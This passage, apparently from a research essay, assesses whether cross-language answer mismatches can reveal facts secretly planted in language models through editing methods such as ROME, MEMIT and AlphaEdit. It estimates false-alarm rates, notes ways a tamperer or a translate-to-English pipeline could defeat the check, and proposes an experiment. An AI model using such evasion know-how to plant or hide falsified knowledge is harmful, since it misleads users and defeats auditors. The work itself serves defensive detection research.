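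Testing more languages makes it more likely that the answer in at least one will differ. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 383 ECLeKTic questions in 12 languages. It answered 9 correctly in every language, 202 in only some, and 172 in none. Of the 211 questions it answered correctly in at least one language, it therefore missed 96% in at least one other. It answered none of 150 questions about prehistory correctly in all 42 languages tested. A checker who flagged every difference among a dozen languages would flag almost every obscure fact that the model gets right in any of them.

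There is less evidence on how many edited facts would show a mismatch. Ifergan and colleagues' transfer rates for English ROME edits to Mistral-7B allow a rough estimate. If nearly all the edits that transferred to another language also worked in English, about 23% of edits appeared in English but not in Spanish, and about 65% in English but not in Chinese.

The third and fourth rows of the table combine these estimates with the false alarm rates from Wang and colleagues' work on Llama 2 7B. The last row uses Ifergan and colleagues' averages for BLOOM-7B in languages with different scripts. That row's mismatch rate for edited facts is an upper limit.

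| Rates | Edited facts with a mismatch | Unedited facts with a mismatch | Flagged facts that are edited, if 10 in 10,000 are | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 60% | 20% | 0.3% | 25% |
| Assumed, with a reference model | 60% | 1% | 5.7% | 87% |
| English and Spanish | 23% | 11% | 0.2% | 19% |
| English and Chinese | 65% | 38% | 0.2% | 16% |
| BLOOM, different scripts | 92% | 64% | 0.1% | 14% |

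The measured rates are less favourable than the assumed ones. The important quantity is the ratio of the two mismatch rates, which is 3 in the first row but about 2 for Spanish, 1.7 for Chinese and 1.4 for BLOOM. Testing in Chinese exposes far more edits than testing in Spanish but also causes far more false alarms, so neither language is clearly better.

These are rough estimates. The Spanish and Chinese rows combine two models and two sets of facts, and all the models in the last three rows are several years old. The scoring counts any reply other than the expected one as a mismatch, including a different name for the same thing or unusable text. A checker who compared meanings and repeated each question should get fewer false alarms.

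### When one language stands apart

A more specific pattern might distinguish edits from ignorance: the model consistently gives one answer in its best language, but usually gives a different answer, the same one each time, in other languages. For example, it might answer "Rome" ten times out of ten in English, which is probably its best language, but "Paris" nine times out of ten in Chinese and seven out of ten in Hindi.

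Ordinary ignorance should look different. Piratla and colleagues argue that models usually lean towards the same answer in every language but are less sure of it in some. In the language of the Wikipedia page, the model gives the right answer confidently. In other languages, its answers scatter around the right one. For cases like this, they derive a lower limit on how often the model gives its favourite answer in the other language:

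$$
c_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)^{1-\gamma} \left( \dfrac{1-c_s}{c_s} \right)^{\gamma}}
$$

Here c_s is the probability of the model's most probable answer in the source language, c_t is the probability of that same answer in the other language, and m is the number of possible answers. γ measures how much of the model's preference among the answers remains in the other language. It is 1 if the preferences are unchanged and approaches 0 as the answers become equally probable.

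For example, with ten possible answers and a γ of 0.5, a model that gives its most common answer 95% of the time in English should give the same answer at least 59% of the time in Hindi. If the English figure is 99%, the Hindi minimum is 77%. Under this account, a model that is almost certain of "Rome" in English wouldn't usually answer "Paris" in Hindi. An edit could cause that mismatch by changing the most common answer in English alone.

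The limit assumes that the model ranks the possible answers in the same order in both languages. Piratla and colleagues estimate that this holds for the disagreement on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of questions in a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. If the remaining disagreements persisted through repeated questioning, the false alarm rate would be between 5% and 10%. A persistent mismatch would then raise the estimated probability of tampering from 10% to between 40% and 57%, assuming that 60% of edited facts still showed one.

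However, the 90% estimate may be too optimistic for this purpose. It compares the source language with the average of the other eleven, so it could miss a single language that consistently disagrees. But when Piratla and colleagues looked at a few of the consistent disagreements, they found translation errors, such as the "Rock Basement" festival becoming "Rock Cellar" in the Chinese question. Translating the questions back would catch some of these errors.

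Requiring the other languages to agree should remove more false alarms. If a model guesses independently in three languages among ten equally likely answers, all three guesses match only 1% of the time. Guesses are rarely so evenly spread, though, and if the model picks the same popular answer half the time in each language, all three give it 12.5% of the time. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when the shared answer is the obvious guess, such as a country's largest city when the question asks for its capital.

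The stricter rule also misses more edits, because it works only when the model knew the original answer in several languages. Requiring the answers in all other languages to agree would probably limit the test to famous facts.

Edits also spread to related languages, so the edited language may not be the only one that gives the edited answer. An English edit could reach German and Spanish but not Hindi or Chinese, which would put the edited answer in the majority. The checker should look at which languages agree as well as how many, since this split would fit an English edit. Nobody has tested whether any of these patterns is more common among edited facts than among unedited ones.

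### Cases that break the pattern

A legitimate update made only in English, such as a new Prime Minister's name, can look identical to tampering. Ordinary training could have the same effect if the newer text is mostly in English. *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024) scores timeliness separately from accuracy, and a checker would also need to separate the two. The test is easier to interpret for facts that don't change, such as birthplaces, but a tamperer may be more interested in facts that do change.

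A cross-language test can raise false alarms and miss edits when a model gives a fact correctly in only one language. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they often failed to give a fact in one language that they gave correctly in another. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all the other languages, the correct answer looks like an edit. And if someone edits the fact in the only language where it was correct, the model's answers in the other languages won't include the original fact to contradict the new one. Requiring steady agreement among the other languages reduces the false alarms but doesn't help detect the missed edits.

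A service that translates every question into English first would defeat the test. The edited model would receive only English questions, and every user would get "Rome" in their own language. An operator could have an honest reason to do this, because translation can make some models more accurate. When Piratla and colleagues had models translate ECLeKTic questions into English before answering, the share answered correctly in both languages rose from 24% to 36% for DeepSeek-R1. The gains were small for the two Gemini models, and both GPT models did slightly worse. A checker could try to detect translation with a question that depends on the original wording, such as how many characters a Hindi word has, but a good system might also pass the original text to the model, which could then answer correctly.

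Training text can also make a model answer differently in one language without any edit to the model. A study in *Nature* found that ChatGPT and Claude described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, according to online.ua's *Дослідники помітили політичне "лицемірство" ChatGPT і Claude*. The researchers found about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in open training datasets that overlapped heavily with text from state-controlled media. Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the study, describes how governments can influence models indirectly this way in an interview with Kirchner and Sahay, *Wenn der Chatbot auf Chinesisch ganz anders antwortet als auf Englisch*. The differences are mostly in judgements rather than simple facts, but disputed facts could follow the same pattern. Someone might reasonably call this tampering with the training data, though online.ua cautions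 that the difference doesn't prove direct interference by states.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the idea with existing editing methods and questions. They would start with facts that a model states correctly and consistently in at least two languages, and pair those it recalls about equally reliably. They would then edit one fact from each pair, chosen at random. Without the pairing, a detector might only learn to tell well-known facts from obscure ones. Researchers should test the unedited facts both in the edited model, where edits to other facts could change its answers, and in an untouched copy.

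The edits should vary as much as a real tamperer's might:

- ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in English and in other languages;
- the same false fact entered in several languages, and methods designed to edit every language;
- falsehoods taught with synthetic documents;
- true updates, to see how often the test mistakes them for tampering.

The facts should also come from more than one dataset. Verma and colleagues found that English AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B scored 90% in German with facts from CounterFact but only 59% with facts from zsRE.

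Testing larger current models may require changes to the editing methods. Many of these models, including GLM-4.5-Air, use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. GLM-4.5-Air chooses 8 of 128, plus one that is always active. ROME was designed for models with a single feed-forward block per layer. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that a model may be inconsistent across languages partly because it uses different experts for them. If a Hindi question doesn't reach the expert edited in English, the edit would have no direct effect on the answer. Mismatches might then be more common than in the models tested so far, but this is a guess.

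For each edited fact in each test language, the researchers would count how often the model gives the edited answer, the original answer or something else. This would show how often the original answer survives, which most earlier experiments did not count. The researchers should report results separately for facts the model knew in one language, in two, and in nearly all of them.

The researchers should then compare the cross-language test with two others. The first would use only English paraphrases, again with 150 questions per fact, to show whether translation adds anything beyond repetition. The second would be a classifier that uses output probabilities, like the one in *Has this Fact been Edited?*. Mao and colleagues found that such classifiers generalise poorly to editing methods that were not in their training data, so the researchers should test the classifier on at least one such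 method.

To compare the tests fairly, researchers should set each one to the same false alarm rate, such as 1%, using one group of unedited facts, and then measure how many edits it finds in a new group. This requires many unedited facts. With 1,000 of them and ten false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 facts and 100 false alarms, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Even 10,000 facts would be too few to establish the 0.06% rate that a large scan would need, but they would be enough to show whether a test is useful for checking a suspected fact.
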